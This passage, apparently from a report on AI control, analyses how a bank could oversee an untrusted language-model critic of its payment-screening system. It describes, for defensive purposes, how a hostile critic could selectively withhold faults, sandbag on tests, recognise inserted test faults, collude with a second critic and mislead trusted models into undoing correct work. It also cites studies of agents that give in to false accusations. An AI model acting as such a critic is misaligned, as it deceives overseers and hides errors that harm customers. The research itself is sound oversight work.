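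The bank could instead reward the critic for finding faults the bank already knows about, as OpenAI did when it trained CriticGPT to find bugs that contractors had inserted. The critic then loses points for omitting a known fault, however unwelcome that fault is. But this only teaches the critic to report faults like the known ones. If it could recognise the cases used to test it, it might report every fault in those and still report selectively elsewhere.

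### Reviewing cases the critic passed over

The bank could have staff review a random sample of the refusals that the critic didn't flag. After the critic has flagged the 50 mistakes in Ashby, 1,950 refusals remain, including the 50 mistakes in Benton. A random sample of 100 would contain two or three of the Benton mistakes on average, and would have about a 7 percent chance of containing none. Two or three mistakes would show that the critic had left something out, but would be unlikely to reveal a pattern.

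A better plan is to sample each town separately. A review of 100 unflagged refusals in each town would find about five of the mistakes in Benton and none in Ashby, where none remain. The chance of finding none in Benton is under 1 percent. At ten minutes a case, the 200 reviews would take about 33 hours.

This works only if the bank thinks to compare the towns. The critic might favour people of a certain age, customers of a certain employer or applicants who used a certain broker, and the bank can't draw a separate sample for every grouping. Sampling is also poor at finding rare omissions. If the critic hides one very important mistake among 2,000 refusals, a sample of 100 has a 5 percent chance of including it.

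Reviewers also have to recognise mistakes without the critic's help. If they noticed only half of the wrong refusals, they would find two or three in the sample from Benton instead of five. The sample can help estimate how many faults remain unreported, but when reviewers find one, they can't tell whether the critic withheld it or missed it.

### Requiring a verdict on every case

The bank could instead make the critic label each of the 2,000 refusals "right", "wrong" or "unsure". The critic could then protect the mistakes in Benton only by labeling them "right" or "unsure". Each false "right" would be on record, and a customer's complaint might later disprove it.

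These labels also allow the bank, instead of the critic, to select which cases get reviewed. If the critic labels 20 decisions "wrong" and the bank has time to review five, the bank can draw the five at random. The critic then can't influence which of the 20 the reviewers see, which removes the 14 bits of choice. The bank can apply its flag cap to the cases it draws and not to the labels.

The critic can still claim an honest mistake, so the problem Dye studied remains. If the bank knows its critic misses about a fifth of faults, it expects about ten misses in each town. The critic could mislabel 13 mistakes in Benton and seven in Ashby without attracting much attention. This bias is much smaller than the original 50 to none, so the requirement is worthwhile even though it doesn't force the critic to be honest.

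The bank could look for this bias by taking Ashby refusals that the critic labelled "wrong", changing the addresses to Benton and resubmitting them. This would immediately reveal a simple preference for one town. However, a capable critic might recognise the altered files, and the bank would again have to guess which detail to change.

A fixed format for flags addresses steering through emphasis. Each flag could contain only a case number, the rule that the program broke and the record that proves it. The bank could then shuffle the flags and show them to reviewers one at a time. The critic could no longer describe one town's mistakes as clear and the other's as doubtful, or arrange true facts into a misleading story.

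But the critic in the original example could fill in 50 perfect forms for Ashby and none for Benton. A fixed format also excludes some faults. If the form has no field for "these two rules work badly together", an honest critic can't report that problem, and a hostile one has a good excuse for not mentioning it.

### Adding a second critic

A second critic could report what the first one leaves out, but it won't catch everything, because models tend to miss the same faults.

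Adding a second critic can make matters worse. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies informed parties who each decide what to tell the same decision-maker. When revealing information carries a penalty, each party may reveal less because the others are also speaking, and the decision-maker can end up worse off than with fewer sources. Each may reveal more if the penalty is for hiding information instead.

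Flag caps and penalties for rejected flags both discourage critics from reporting faults, so two critics might each hold back and leave the work to the other. The bank would do better to also penalise a critic for failing to report faults that turn up later. This would penalise honest misses as well, because the bank can't tell them apart from deliberate silence.

The remedy fails completely when both critics prefer the same outcome. If both prefer Ashby, both will report its 50 mistakes and neither will mention Benton. The bank gains no new information, but it may feel more confident because two critics have independently reported nothing wrong in Benton. Two copies of one model are especially likely to behave this way, and may not need to communicate to do so.

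Buying the second critic from another developer lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. If the bank trains both critics on the same adjudicator's verdicts, both will learn to avoid reporting the kinds of faults that this adjudicator tends to reject, even if the two models began with quite different aims.

The bank could give the critics opposing incentives by rewarding the second one only for confirmed faults that the first left out. The second critic can then earn a reward for each mistake that the first hides in Benton. This should work on critics that mainly pursue a high score, but it won't work on a critic that would give up reward to protect those mistakes.

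The people in Benton have a clearer interest in exposing the mistakes than any model does. If the bank tells refused applicants why it turned them down and lets them appeal, some will find errors that both critics kept quiet about. Others wouldn't appeal because they didn't understand the reason or didn't think it worth the trouble. Appeals also wouldn't reveal wrongly approved loans, since the people who received them have no reason to complain.

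## From an upheld criticism to a changed system

An upheld flag confirms a problem, but someone still has to fix it. The critic's influence depends on who makes the fix and how much of the critic's message they use. The bank has five main options, listed here from least to most influence for the critic.

| Repair | Who or what determines the new behaviour | What one upheld flag can change |
|---|---|---|
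| The bank reverses one decision | Nobody, if there is only one other outcome | One payment |
| A person edits a rule | The person's view of what went wrong | Every payment the rule covers |
| The trusted model revises its work after reading the critique | The model, influenced by the critic's words | One piece of work, in any way the model can write |
| The critic suggests the fix | The critic, unless someone rejects or rewrites it | Everything the fix touches |
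| The trusted model trains on critiques | The training process | Everything the model does afterwards |

### Reversals and rule changes

Reversing a single payment decision gives the critic little influence, but changing a rule can affect many other payments. Suppose the program holds a payment when the customer's name scores at least 80 out of 100 for similarity to a name on the sanctions list. The critic correctly flags a hold on an innocent customer who scored 84, and a programmer raises the threshold to 85. This releases the customer's payment, along with 40 others a day that the program used to hold. If three of those 40 go to sanctioned parties, one correct flag has led to three serious errors a day. The critic never mentioned the threshold, but it could easily have predicted what the programmer would do.

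The bank can catch this by running the old and new rules on last month's payments and having a person examine every payment whose outcome differs. It could also make a narrower repair, such as an exception for this one customer. Exceptions are safer, but they leave the general fault in place, and a long list of them becomes hard to maintain. With either repair, every payment whose outcome changes should count towards the bank's limit on the critic's influence.

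### When the trusted model revises its own work

If the trusted system is a small language model that drafts contracts, flagging a clause doesn't imply what the right clause would be. The bank could show the model the critique and ask it to try again. This helps only if the model fixes more clauses than it spoils.

In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) measured both effects in fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An auditing model checked whether the reasoning in each answer supported its conclusion, without knowing the right answer. The model that wrote the answer then revised its work.

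The researchers added confident but false hints to 500 school mathematics problems, which lowered the models' accuracy by 4 to 9 points. A firmly worded audit then raised the accuracy of all six models. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, rose from 90.2 to 96.6 percent. In one case, Llama had calculated 45 but answered 50 to agree with the hint, and the auditor pointed out the contradiction. Such an error is easy to repair because the right answer is already in the model's working.

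On 1,000 questions about cause and effect, Llama gained 9.7 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 8.0, while the other three models changed by no more than about 2 points in either direction. Depending on the model, 21 to 32 percent of correct answers became wrong after the audit. About half of the errors the auditor detected remained uncorrected.

The two models that gained most had started with only 41 and 33 percent of their answers right, so they had many errors to fix. When a trusted system is usually right, revision can spoil many more right answers. Suppose the bank's decisions came from a model that, when criticised, spoils 21 percent of its right decisions and corrects half of its wrong ones. If the bank sent it all 278 of the well-meaning critic's flags, the model would correct 40 errors and create about 42. If the bank sent only the flags the adjudicator upheld, the model would correct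 36 errors and create about four, leaving 68 errors a day. Reversing every decision with an upheld flag would leave 48. Revision therefore makes sense mainly when the flag doesn't already determine the answer.

The critic's tone also affects accuracy. On the mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.4 percent with no audit, 94.4 percent with a polite audit and 98.0 percent with a firm one. On the questions about cause and effect, a firm tone made GPT-3.5 abandon more of its correct answers without fixing any more errors. A hostile critic could choose whichever tone did the most damage, which is another reason for the bank to require a fixed format.

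Revision can appear to help or hurt depending on which model grades the answers. Chang and Geng had two models judge the same responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and revision produced a net gain of 30 correct answers by GPT-4o's grading but a net loss of 11 by GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 is the stronger judge and probably the more accurate one, so a bank that relied on a weak judge might keep a revision process that was making its system worse.

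### When the accusation is false

Some false flags will get past the adjudicator, and the trusted model will then face criticism of correct work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, using CAVE-Bench, a test of 365 tasks for AI agents.

Each task begins with correct work, which the agent has just completed or has inherited along with a record of the reasons for it. Someone then blames the work for a later problem, without saying what to change. The agent can see evidence that supports the work but can't get the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for more evidence. In one task, a manager blames an approved security certificate for a fault on a website. Software then attempts 60 secure connections to the site to measure the damage. All 60 succeed if the agent kept the certificate's setting and fail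 if it removed it.

The 14 models damaged correct work in 12.5 to 60.1 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 19.7 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 48.2 percent. The small model Qwen-3.5-9B, the closest to what a bank might use as a trusted model, damaged correct work in 60 percent of runs.

Strong and weak models tended to fail in different ways. In 95 percent of the runs where Qwen-3.5-9B caused damage, it had accepted the blame without making full use of the evidence. When Claude Opus 5 caused damage, it had usually cited the evidence in favour of the work first. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol likewise acknowledged that no replacement was available and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, then removed it. Telling a trusted model to look at the evidence first may therefore not be enough.

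Accusations did more harm when they came from someone in authority or appeared in the project's own instructions. A flag that the adjudicator has upheld would probably carry similar authority, so the trusted model may be especially unlikely to resist it when it is false.

Mao and colleagues also tested safeguards on two of the models, which together had damaged correct work in 41.9 percent of runs. A written rule requiring the agent to have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13.2 percent. Software that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in to a false accusation reduced it to 10.8 percent. Every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have had a perfect score, and the results don't show how often the safeguards would stop an agent from acting on valid criticism.

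### When the critic suggests the fix

A suggested fix gives the trusted model something specific to copy. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind took the tasks in six existing tests and added plausible but wrong suggestions, such as ones that pointed to the wrong file or blamed the wrong cause. For most of the tests, the model that wrote the suggestions could see the right answer, and a very capable hostile critic might have much the same advantage.

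Scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and test. The largest fall was on command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate dropped from 67.4 to 36.0 percent. On software bugs, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate dropped from 90.0 to 75.5 percent. A user made these suggestions before the agent had done any work. A model might be less likely to change work it has already finished, but CAVE-Bench gives little reason to expect this.

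Agents resisted misleading suggestions better when they could test their own work. Even when told to always follow the misleading suggestion, they fixed 50 to 61 percent of the software bugs, because they ran tests and corrected themselves. A general warning about misleading suggestions was less reliable: it eliminated the drop in Gemini 3.7 Flash's performance on the command-line tasks but hardly reduced the drop on the software bugs.

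*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) compared good and bad advice directly. Six models attempted 24 tasks that involved finding a safe download, choosing the best online listing while avoiding a scam, or picking a code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5, the adviser, had the right answer and was instructed either to help or to mislead.

Without advice, the models succeeded about 71 percent of the time. The table shows their approximate success rates with advice, calculated from the average changes that Robinson and colleagues report.

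| Protection | Helpful adviser | Malicious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 30.6% |
| A warning that advice may be manipulative | 75.5% | 48.7% |
| Separate evaluation of the advice | 73.9% | 67.0% |

The models often followed malicious recommendations even though they could often tell the advice was bad. When the researchers asked them to rate the recommended actions from −1 to 1, they gave malicious recommendations −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54.

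The separate evaluation uses this ability. One query infers the action the adviser wants. Another rates that action without access to the adviser's words, and a third produces an action without any advice. A formula then weighs the two actions using an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, which is updated after each rating.

This removes most of the harm from a malicious adviser, but also most of the benefit from a helpful one, since 73.9 percent is barely better than the models did alone. On these averages, the protection is worth having if the adviser has more than about a 32 percent chance of being malicious. That threshold is rough because there were so few tasks, and it would be lower if bad advice did more harm than good advice prevented.

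### Where "never acts" stops being a fair description

The claim that the critic never acts is fair when someone else decides both whether to make a change and what it should be. This is the case when a person edits a rule after their own investigation. It is also the case for a reversal, because the critic's explanation can't alter what the reversal does.

The description stops being fair when the critic's own words go into a system that acts and nothing independent checks the result. This can first happen when the trusted model revises its work after reading a critique. Although the trusted model writes the new version, results from CAVE-Bench suggest that a hostile critic could often get it to undo correct work without naming the change it wanted.

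The bank can avoid this by giving the model only the flagged passage and the evidence, or by having a person check the revision before anyone uses it. If the critic also suggests the fix, it is acting as an adviser, and the bank needs to check both the fault and the fix independently. Training on critiques gives the critic even more influence, because its effect remains after the bank has switched the critic off.

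### Keeping the old version unless the new one is better

When a repair changes the system itself, the bank can keep the old version unless the new one scores higher on a trusted test. If *b* is the best score so far and *s* is the new version's score, then after each attempt

best score = the larger of *b* and *s*

The score of the version in use can therefore never fall, however bad the critic's proposals are.

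The machine-learning searches that Du and colleagues studied followed this rule. In one of them, the small language model's first choice scored 0.930, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. All seven later choices scored lower, and the last was the worst at 0.651. The model's output kept praising the first choice even as its proposals moved further away from it. The search kept the first choice, whereas adopting each new proposal would have left it with the last.

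Bad proposals still used up some of the limited attempts, so such searches could do worse than random choice. The bank is in a better position because its program would stay as it is without a critic. Under this rule, a bad critic wastes the bank's time but can't lower the program's test score. The bank could waste less time by ignoring the critic for a while after a failed proposal. When Du and colleagues did something similar, the average result rose from slightly below random search to about the same level, though not on every dataset.

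The guarantee covers only the test score, and a worse system can get a better score by luck. Suppose a new matching rule would correct 20 errors a day but create 30. On a test of 1,000 past payments, it would correct two errors and create three on average, but it would beat the old rule about 25 percent of the time. If the critic could get ten such rules tested, and their results were independent, at least one would pass about 94 percent of the time. On a test of 100,000 payments, a rule this bad would almost never pass.

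The bank should therefore use a large test, limit the number of attempts and confirm any success on payments it has not used before. It can also redraw the test payments at random many times and see whether the same version keeps scoring best. Du and colleagues use a similar check to decide how far to trust their own test.

A large test can still miss rare but serious faults. A hostile critic might suggest a rule that corrects 30 common errors a day but also releases every payment to one sanctioned company. If no payment to that company appears in the test, the rule will pass with an excellent score. The bank could therefore list errors that disqualify a new version whatever its average score, such as releasing a payment to a party whose name exactly matches one on the sanctions list. A person should also read the new rule, which they can do if the system is a string-matching program but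 not if it is a retrained language model.

The test's answers must come from a source that the critic can't influence, such as completed investigations. If a model marks the test, the rule is only as reliable as that model. With GPT-4o as judge, the rule would have accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's revisions as an improvement, and with GPT-5.2 it would have rejected them. The critic also shouldn't see the test cases, because it could then propose changes that work only on those cases.

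This rule helps little with individual payments, because if the bank had a trusted test that gave the right answer for a new payment, it wouldn't need the critic.

### Training the trusted model on critiques

So far, the critic has influenced one decision or one version of the program at a time. The bank could instead use the critic's past critiques to train a small trusted model to make fewer mistakes.

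In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this on simulated customer service and online shopping tasks. A student model attempted each task, and an expert model reviewed every step. When a step was wrong, the expert explained the mistake and wrote a better step. The researchers then trained the student to produce both the explanation and the better step. The expert was not used after training.

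Adding the explanations to the training worked better than training on the better steps alone, by 8.4 points on average across four student models and two kinds of task. The largest difference was for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, a small model that completed 24.3 percent of the shopping tasks before training. Training on the better steps raised this to 31.6 percent, and adding the explanations raised it to 58.9 percent.

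When the researchers trained the same model on the explanations alone, it still reached 54.8 percent. A model can therefore learn much of the new behaviour from the explanations, so forbidding the critic to suggest fixes would do little to limit its influence if the bank trained on its critiques.

The expert could see the right actions and the marking criteria for each task, which a bank's critic might not have. Without this information, the gains for the three smaller students were 7.5 points lower on average. A bank could supply similar information for old cases that it has fully investigated, but not for new ones.

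Zeng and colleagues did not test a hostile expert. Their method might also make a model easier to mislead, even if the expert is honest. In the training data, a message after each wrong step says that the step was wrong, and the student learns to explain its mistake and correct it. Correct steps are never followed by such a message, so the student never sees a false accusation and could learn to admit a mistake whenever anyone accuses it, the behaviour that did so much damage in CAVE-Bench. The researchers didn't test for this. A bank could try to prevent it by adding false accusations to the training data, along with replies that defend the work.

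Training also weakens the bank's reasons for trusting the model. The new version behaves differently and may be much more capable, so the bank would have to vet it again.

### Learning to accept the critic's advice

A different problem arises if the bank trains the trusted model while the critic is still advising it, and rewards the model for good final results. A stronger critic's advice will usually be right, so the model can earn a high reward by always accepting it. If it learns to do so, it no longer constrains the critic, although it still formally makes every decision.

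Suppose 95 percent of the critic's flags in training are right, and the trusted model reaches the right verdict 90 percent of the time when it checks a flag itself. Accepting every flag is then right more often than checking, so training teaches the trusted model not to check. A hostile critic could behave well throughout training and start raising false flags afterwards.

This outcome isn't inevitable. Suppose the critic is also in training, and its reward depends on whether the trusted model accepts its advice. If the model accepted everything, the critic would get the full reward for any advice and would have no incentive to keep it useful. The advice might then get worse, and the model would have a reason to start checking again. But this correction only happens if the advice gets worse during training, when the bank can still measure the results. A critic that was waiting for a better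 opportunity would keep its advice good until that opportunity came.

The bank could make half the flags in training false. Accepting every flag would then be right only 50 percent of the time, while checking would still be right 90 percent. The trusted model would learn to check, though perhaps only for the kinds of false flag the bank included. The safest choice is to avoid training the trusted model on results it achieves with the critic's help. But a critic still in training can learn what a fixed model tends to accept.

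### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training on a critic's output could also pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the filtered sequences, and the copy developed a preference for owls too. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, and the effect also appeared when the training data was code or written reasoning.

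The effect depends on the teacher and student starting out the same, and it generally disappeared when they came from different base models. The researchers also proved that if both start with the same internal settings, a small enough training step on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher and will generally move it closer, whatever the output is about. The effect also requires training, since showing a model the numbers in a prompt didn't pass on the trait.

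A bank's critic will usually be larger than its trusted model, so the two can't have started with the same settings, and this kind of transfer is unlikely. It becomes a real possibility if both are versions of one model, such as an older version that the bank has vetted and trusts, and a newer one that it uses as the critic. Removing suspicious critiques wouldn't solve the problem, because critiques can pass on the trait without containing any sign of it that a reader would recognise.

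Choosing a trusted model with a different base from the critic's should prevent this, but the model could still learn the wrong lesson from the explicit content of the critiques. If the critic repeatedly writes that the bank was wrong to hold payments to a certain company, any model trained on its critiques may learn to release those payments.

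## What bank model validation shows, and how to test a critic

The closest established practice comes from banking. Large banks use statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default (fail to repay). With a regulator's permission, European banks can also use these models to work out how much capital they must hold against losses. Some banks keep a simple, approved model and run a more complex machine-learning model beside it as a *challenger model*. The bank uses only the approved model's estimates to calculate its capital, and tests them against the challenger's estimates.

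### A simple model and its challenger

Suppose the approved model gives 2,000 self-employed borrowers an average 2 percent chance of default, and the challenger gives the same people 5 percent. Over the next year 90 of them default, which is 4.5 percent. The approved model's estimate was too low, and the bank's validation staff, who test models that other people built, must find out why. The model may not account for irregular income, or the year may have been unusual. The bank then decides, without the challenger, whether to add a variable, raise its estimates for this group or change nothing.

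In 2021 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for banks in the European Union, asked the industry how it used machine learning in the credit models that banks use to set their capital. *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) summarises the answers. IRB stands for "internal ratings-based", the regulators' term for this use of a bank's own models. Most banks with such models still relied on forms of regression, a fairly simple statistical method. Some used or planned to use machine-learning challengers to check whether the approved model's results were robust and whether it relied on the right variables.

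Respondents confirmed that the findings from this kind of validation were hard to interpret and resolve. One likely reason is that a challenger produces a different number without an explanation. Respondents most often explained machine-learning models with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. These values can show that the challenger gave a lot of weight to a borrower's recent overdrafts, but not whether it was right to do so. A language model can explain its objection in words, which makes a finding easier to resolve if the explanation is true.

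This is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The EBA received only 14 responses, eight of them from associations, and urges caution because banks had little experience with these methods. In the EBA's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, a respondent speaking for several firms describes one case in which a firm used a neural network to challenge a new default model for unsecured retail loans. The respondent also suggests using machine learning to look for patterns that a finished model does not capture. This is closer to criticism, because such a pattern points to something missing from the approved model.

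The EBA lets banks retrain a challenger on new data whenever they like, as long as the approved model stays the same. Changes to the approved model fall under strict rules. The challenger can have this freedom because it has no authority. A bank could likewise upgrade its critic without vetting the trusted system again, but it would have to retest the critic, since a new version might have different abilities and aims.

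### Newer European guidance

The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, clarified its position on machine learning when it revised its guide to internal models (ECB, 2025). The current version (ECB, 2026) covers machine learning in challenger tools, among other uses. The ECB expects more of banks that rely on complex methods for important tasks. A bank should be able to show that a complex model performs well enough to justify its complexity. If it switches from a largely traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning, it should generally treat this as a material change, the category that gets the most scrutiny.

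The ECB also tells banks not to split a material change into several smaller ones. If a model updates itself, the bank should prevent material changes from taking effect automatically and watch for small changes that add up to a large one. The same precaution would help against a hostile critic. Suppose a series of correct flags leads programmers to raise the payment program's matching threshold from 80 to 82, then to 84, and eventually to 90. Each version might pass a comparison with the one before it, even though the final program misses many sanctioned parties that the original would have caught. So the bank should also compare each new version with the one it first vetted.

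European regulators have recently made it easier to replace an approved model, so more now depends on the bank's own tests. Banks used to need the ECB's approval before any material change, and sometimes had to run their old and new models in parallel for long periods, according to Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes*. Since October 1, they have been able to make such a change shortly after applying. The EBA (2026) has also significantly reduced the number of changes that count as material.

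### Effective challenge

In 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced guidance from 2011 (SR 11-7). Both versions rely on *effective challenge*, in which objective experts analyse a model critically and bring about changes where needed. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve wrote that this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". Under SR 26-2, these experts should have the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made.

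An untrusted critic has expertise but no standing, because the arrangement deliberately denies it any power to change the system. A person with real authority must therefore supply the standing. Suppose the critic correctly reports that the bank's most profitable lending rule underestimates losses. If a junior analyst upholds the flag but can't persuade the head of lending to change the rule, the rule will keep underestimating losses.

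The critic's independence is less clear. The critic doesn't work for the team that built the model and has no career to protect, so it may object where an employee would keep quiet. But independence matters because it helps people stay objective, and nobody has established that the critic is objective. The bank doesn't know what the critic is trying to achieve, a problem that the older guidance's word "incentives" describes well.

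The adjudicator needs independence too. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing payments quickly has a reason to reject flags against releasing them. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that SR 26-2 puts less emphasis on independent validation than SR 11-7, which dealt in detail with reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. The regulators now say that the quality of a review matters more than the organisation chart. The ECB is stricter. It expects banks to keep validation staff separate from developers, and it expects an outside firm that helped build a bank's models to wait for some time before validating any there.

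SR 26-2 has limited force. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, because the regulators consider both new and quickly changing. It doesn't cover fixed rule-based software with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory either. The payment-screening arrangement could fall outside the guidance altogether, because the trusted program matches strings by fixed rules and the critic is a language model. If a language model criticised a statistical credit model instead, the guidance would apply to the credit model but not to its critic.

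The regulators still expect banks to control such tools through their general risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, announced that they planned to ask for information in "the near future" about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026).

### When the challenger takes over

In a *champion-challenger scheme*, a challenger model can replace the model in use, called the champion, if it does better. The respondent to the EBA thought a significantly better challenger should ideally take over, but found this difficult under the rules at the time.

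In *PDx*, Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) tested a scheme that makes such replacements routine. They simulated it on past loans, including personal loans from the American company Lending Club. Before each new month, they retrained four kinds of model in two ways, once with the newest loans added to the old data and once with the oldest loans also dropped. They then scored the champion and the challengers on recent loans whose outcomes were known. Their algorithm compares only these scores and replaces the champion with a challenger that scores higher, though they also describe people reviewing how the models reach their predictions.

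By the twelfth month, the updated model was somewhat better at ranking the Lending Club borrowers. Given a random pair of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who didn't, it rated the defaulter as riskier 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 percent for a model left unchanged all year. The 30 percent of loans that the updated model ranked riskiest contained 55.4 percent of the defaulters, compared with 53.2 percent for the unchanged model.

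These gains are modest, but a bank misses them if it keeps relying on an old model. Borrowers change, and every kind of model that Amed and colleagues left unchanged became less accurate. A bank that uses its challenger only as a critic needs another way to keep the approved model up to date, such as having its own staff retrain it.

Letting the winning challenger take over would defeat the purpose of confining an untrusted model to criticism. The model would be promoted to making decisions because of its good record as a challenger, but a hostile model could earn that record honestly and misbehave afterwards. The rule also requires no minimum margin, so if one champion and eight challengers were equally good, chance alone would replace the champion in about eight months out of nine.

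### What a statistical challenger can't teach

The comparison is limited mainly because a statistical challenger has no motive to mislead. It can be badly wrong, but its errors come from its data and design, not from targeting the borrowers where errors would do the most damage. It gives an estimate for every borrower, so it can't selectively leave some out. It also makes no arguments, so it can't learn which ones persuade the validation staff.

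Another advantage of credit models is that a lender eventually finds out who defaulted, whereas the payment-screening bank may never learn of some errors. This takes time, however. Amed and colleagues counted a Lending Club loan as bad if the borrower fell 90 days behind within a year, so even their newest usable loans were about a year old.

Banking practice is therefore useful evidence about how to organise criticism, for example by giving someone the authority to act on it, but it provides almost no evidence about whether such an organisation would withstand a critic trying to deceive it. The ECB expects banks to examine their checking tools as well as their models. Banks should review the tools they use to explain machine-learning models at least once a year, but an untrusted critic needs much more probing tests than these reviews.

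### Comparing the critic with the adjudicator

The bank can begin by testing the critic on payments it has already investigated thoroughly, so that it knows which decisions were right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends such an audit before relying on a critic, to see whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Suppose the bank collects 500 wrong decisions and 500 right ones. The critic flags 400 of the wrong decisions and 10 of the right ones. The adjudicator, working without the critic's flags, objects to 300 of the wrong decisions and 50 of the right ones. The critic catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms, so its flags could help the adjudicator.

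In this test, 98 percent of the critic's flags are correct. The well-meaning critic from the earlier example has the same detection and false-alarm rates, but only 29 percent of its daily flags are correct because the mix of payments is different. The bank should therefore use the test's detection rate of 80 percent and false-alarm rate of 2 percent to recalculate the share of correct flags for its real mix of payments.

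Even 1,000 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. Ten false flags in 500 are consistent with a true rate from about 1 to 3.6 percent. At the bank, that range means roughly 100 to 360 false flags a day.

To find out whether the adjudicator checks the critic's claims, the bank can show it a mixture of true and false flags and count how many of each it upholds. Some of the false flags should come from a strong model told to make them as convincing as possible, because a test with only honest mistakes would underestimate *V*, the number of right decisions that the adjudicator can be talked out of. Even this test gives only a lower limit on *V*, because the real critic may be more persuasive than the model that wrote the test flags.

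A critic that recognises the test can do well on purpose and behave differently later, or it could do badly on purpose. If it can find 80 percent of the faults but reports only 60 percent in the test, the bank will expect it to miss 40 percent in normal use. The critic could then withhold a quarter of the faults it finds without raising suspicion.

### Inserting known faults

OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code to train CriticGPT, and a bank can use a similar method to test its critic. The bank would alter some of the trusted program's decisions in the copy that the critic reads, without changing the real payments, and count how many of the altered decisions the critic flags.

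If the critic misses a share *m* of such faults, and its misses are independent of each other, the chance that it catches all of *n* inserted faults is

(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A critic that misses 1 percent of faults has a 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9 percent, chance of catching all 300, and a critic that misses more has a smaller chance. If the critic does catch all 300, the bank can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the critic's miss rate is below about 1 percent. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of faults gives approximately this limit. If the critic misses one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

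This result holds only for faults like the inserted ones. If all 300 involve misspelled names, the test doesn't measure whether the critic catches errors involving company ownership. If the bank divides the 300 equally among ten kinds of fault, it has only 30 of each, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate for any one kind is at most about 10 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent for every kind, the bank would need about 3,000 inserted faults. Even then, a critic that protected one company would pass unless the test included that company.

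The critic must also be unable to tell which faults the bank inserted. Suppose a hostile critic withholds half of all real faults but reports every inserted fault that it recognises. If it recognises 90 percent of the inserted faults, it will withhold only about 5 percent of them, and the bank will estimate its miss rate at a tenth of the true figure. If it recognises 99 percent, it will withhold only 0.5 percent and have a 22 percent chance of reporting all 300.

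The critic may recognize inserted faults quite easily. If the bank inserted all 300 in one day, the critic would see about four times as many errors as usual. Inserting ten a day for 30 days would be less obvious. Invented payments may also lack the small irregularities of real ones. The bank could instead take real errors that its staff found that morning and leave them uncorrected in the critic's copy. This is the safest kind of insertion because nothing in the faults is artificial, but the bank needs a way to find them without the critic.

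### Estimating what remains from overlap

A bank that has two independent searches for faults can estimate how many both have missed. Suppose the critic finds 40 real faults in a set of payments, reviewers who haven't seen its flags find 30, and 20 of the faults are on both lists. The critic has found 20 of the reviewers' 30, or two-thirds. If it has also found two-thirds of all the faults, then 40 is two-thirds of the total, and the total is 60. In general,

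estimated total = critic's faults × reviewers' faults ÷ faults found by both

The two lists contain 50 different faults, so about 10 remain unfound. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the true total could plausibly be between 50 and about 70.

The calculation assumes that the critic is as likely to find a fault the reviewers missed as one they found. The table shows what happens when this isn't so.

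| Situation | Critic finds | Reviewers find | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are unrelated | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Another 40 faults are invisible to both | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| The critic reports everything the reviewers will find, plus 10 more | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, so a second language model is a poor substitute for the reviewers. In the last row, the critic deceives more deliberately. It knows of all 60 faults and can predict which 30 the reviewers will notice. It reports those 30 and 10 others but withholds the remaining 20, so the estimate wrongly implies that there are no more faults to find.

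The bank can make this harder by having reviewers examine a random sample of payments in depth. The critic can't predict which payments will be in the sample, but it may still predict which faults reviewers would overlook. Random sampling takes a lot of reviewers' time when faults are rare. If one decision in 100 is wrong, reviewers would have to examine about 3,000 payments to find 30 faults, even if they missed none. At ten minutes each, this would take 500 hours.

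### Running some cases without the critic

None of these tests shows whether the critic reduces the bank's mistakes overall. To find out, the bank can process some payments with the critic and some without it, and investigate both groups in the same way. It should assign the payments to the groups at random, unlike the mammograms in the German breast screening study.

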